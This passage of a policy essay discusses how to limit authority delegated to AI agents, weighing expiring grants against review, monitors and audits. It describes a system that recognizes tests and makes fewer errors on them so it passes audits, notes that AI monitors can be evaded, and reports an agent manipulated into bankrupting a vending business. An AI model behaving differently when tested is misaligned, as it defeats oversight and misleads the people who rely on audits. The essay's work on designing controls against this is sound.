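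The paper proposes that the system list the material it found but left out, with a reason for each omission. Important approvals would require a delay and a written explanation. Every draft would come with a case against it, and an independent office would have to approve the result. The written explanation is probably the weakest of these measures, since reviewers can write anything. The independent office is the strongest, particularly if it has to publish how often it refuses. It should not rely entirely on another AI system, because Pistillo and colleagues note that AI monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch.

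Renewal can also depend on evidence the agent cannot prepare. deVadoss considers a system that is allowed to fail on at most 5% of tasks but actually fails on 6%. An auditor tests it on 400 tasks and approves it if no more than 11 go wrong. If the system recognizes every test and makes 60% fewer errors on tests than on ordinary work, it passes 74% of the time. If the auditor instead secretly picks a random list of real tasks in advance and checks only those afterwards, the system cannot tell which tasks count and passes 0.2% of the time. For the retailer, an accountant could seal a list of random refund numbers at the start of the quarter and look up those refunds at the end.

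If a grant is renewed repeatedly, an unreliable system may eventually pass by luck, even when the test is fair. In deVadoss's simulation of 24 successive tests, about 30% of the systems were borderline cases that should have failed. When the standard stayed the same each time, at least one of them passed in 23% of runs. Halving the permitted chance of error after each test cut that to 1%, but then only 21% of the good systems passed. Short terms therefore make good evidence harder to get, which is a reason to give a well-tested grant a longer term.

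### Authority that passes without a grant

Suppose the agent suggests prices every morning and the owner decides. After a year, the owner has never changed a suggestion. The agent now sets the prices in practice, but none of its 360 permissions covers pricing, so neither expiry nor review would apply. Much of the influence that "gradual disempowerment" describes could shift to AI this way.

Niu gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to judge which childcare benefit claims carried a high risk of fraud. Officials had formal authority to review each file, but in practice families could hardly ever overcome the high-risk label. An end date on the officials' power to collect debts would not have affected the algorithm, because it had no formal power that could expire.

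Delegation can also grow without a new grant. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes cases in which agents applied the original grant for longer or more widely than users had intended. An end date limits a grant's duration but not its breadth. The same paper describes an agent from Anthropic that ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers talked it into cutting prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the business went broke. The agent needed no new permission to do this, and even a one-month term would have ended too late to prevent it.

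The best response is to turn habitual acceptance into a grant. The firm could log how often the owner changes the agent's suggestions. If the owner accepts 95 out of 100, the firm would record that the agent has permission to set prices and give that permission an end date. A high rate of acceptance may only mean that the advice is good, so the firm should also plant a few bad suggestions to test whether the owner is still deciding. An owner who misses them has handed over the decision, and should either take it back or set limits on it.

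The owner could also write down a price before seeing the agent's suggestion, which *Managing the Human Fallback* lists as a way to preserve skill. Doing this for every product would take up most of the time the agent saves, but the owner could do it for ten products a month.

### Grants with clear limits and a reviewer

The best alternative to end dates is one Caputo takes from administrative law, where courts review how an agency reached its decision. A judge who can't tell whether a safety limit is correct can still check whether the agency considered the whole record.

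For AI, this suggests narrow grants with procedures attached. Caputo would let an AI system propose the level of risk at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, with an accountable person making the final decision. The system could also decide how to spend the company's testing budget, but a person would have to approve very large changes. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to publish a list of decisions reserved entirely for humans, such as whether to deploy a new system.

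Unlike an end date, this kind of review can begin on the day something goes wrong, and it can correct one decision without ending the whole grant. A ban on delegating certain decisions also works without anyone having to remember a renewal.

But courts usually act because someone with a stake brings them a case. A company that objects to a new rule will hire lawyers, while nobody will challenge a refund limit left over from Christmas. Bounded grants with review therefore suit decisions that affect people who will notice and complain. They do much less about the forgotten permissions that make up most of the retailer's total, which default expiry handles better.

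### Where review does better

For grants that nobody examines, the choice of default depends on which mistake costs more. If a share *s* is unwanted, expiry is better when

*s* × (cost of keeping an unwanted grant) > (1 − *s*) × (cost of losing a wanted one)

If 30% of grants are unwanted, default expiry is the better choice only when keeping an unwanted grant does at least 2.3 times as much harm as losing a wanted one. If 10% are unwanted, it must do nine times as much. A permission to pay suppliers could easily pass that test, because a stranger might use it to empty the firm's account, while a lapse delays a few invoices. An antibiotic order fails it, because most patients whose approval runs out still need the drug and a gap can do serious harm. Permissions that support a safeguard, such as an agent's access to the fire alarm's maintenance log, also fail.

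The cost of replacing the AI matters too. deVadoss gives an example in which a system that used to fail on 2% of tasks starts to fail on 20%, while a human fallback fails on 1%. Withdrawing the system prevents 19 failures in every 100 tasks, but this is worthwhile only if the human's cost per task is less than 19% of the cost of a failure. A regulator that counts only AI incidents would approve the withdrawal either way, because it doesn't count the cost of human labor.

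Review also works better where software can measure the danger every day, as when the federal government moved from three-year security authorizations to continuous monitoring. A fixed expiry date is then either too late or unnecessary. A principal who reliably examines every grant also gains nothing from expiry, because no unexamined grants are left to lapse.

### Using both on the same grant

A grant can continue under review and still have an end date. In the scheme deVadoss describes, approval ends if a monitor raises an alarm, if anyone changes the system, or if the term runs out. A fallback then takes over the work.

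In the simulations, when the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after an average of 55 tasks. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor caught the change within 1,000 tasks in 45% of cases. A fixed end date with a new test is therefore useful even with a good monitor, because it gives the principal another chance to notice slow declines that the monitor misses.

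Ending an approval when a tool changes would help with tools that gain new functions after the retailer approves them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites an aviation standard for software tools that defines which changes cancel an approval and requires the applicant to prove that a change is harmless. If the definition were too broad, minor updates could trigger constant renewals, so it should cover changes in what the tool can do rather than every new version.

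Suspending a grant should also be easier than restoring it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes that restrictions aimed at a specified risk take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, while restoring authority requires new evidence and independent approval. Under this rule, the retailer's clerk could stop the agent's payments as soon as something looked wrong, but neither the clerk nor the agent could restart them. The rule would achieve very little if the owner restored the payments within the hour without asking what had happened.
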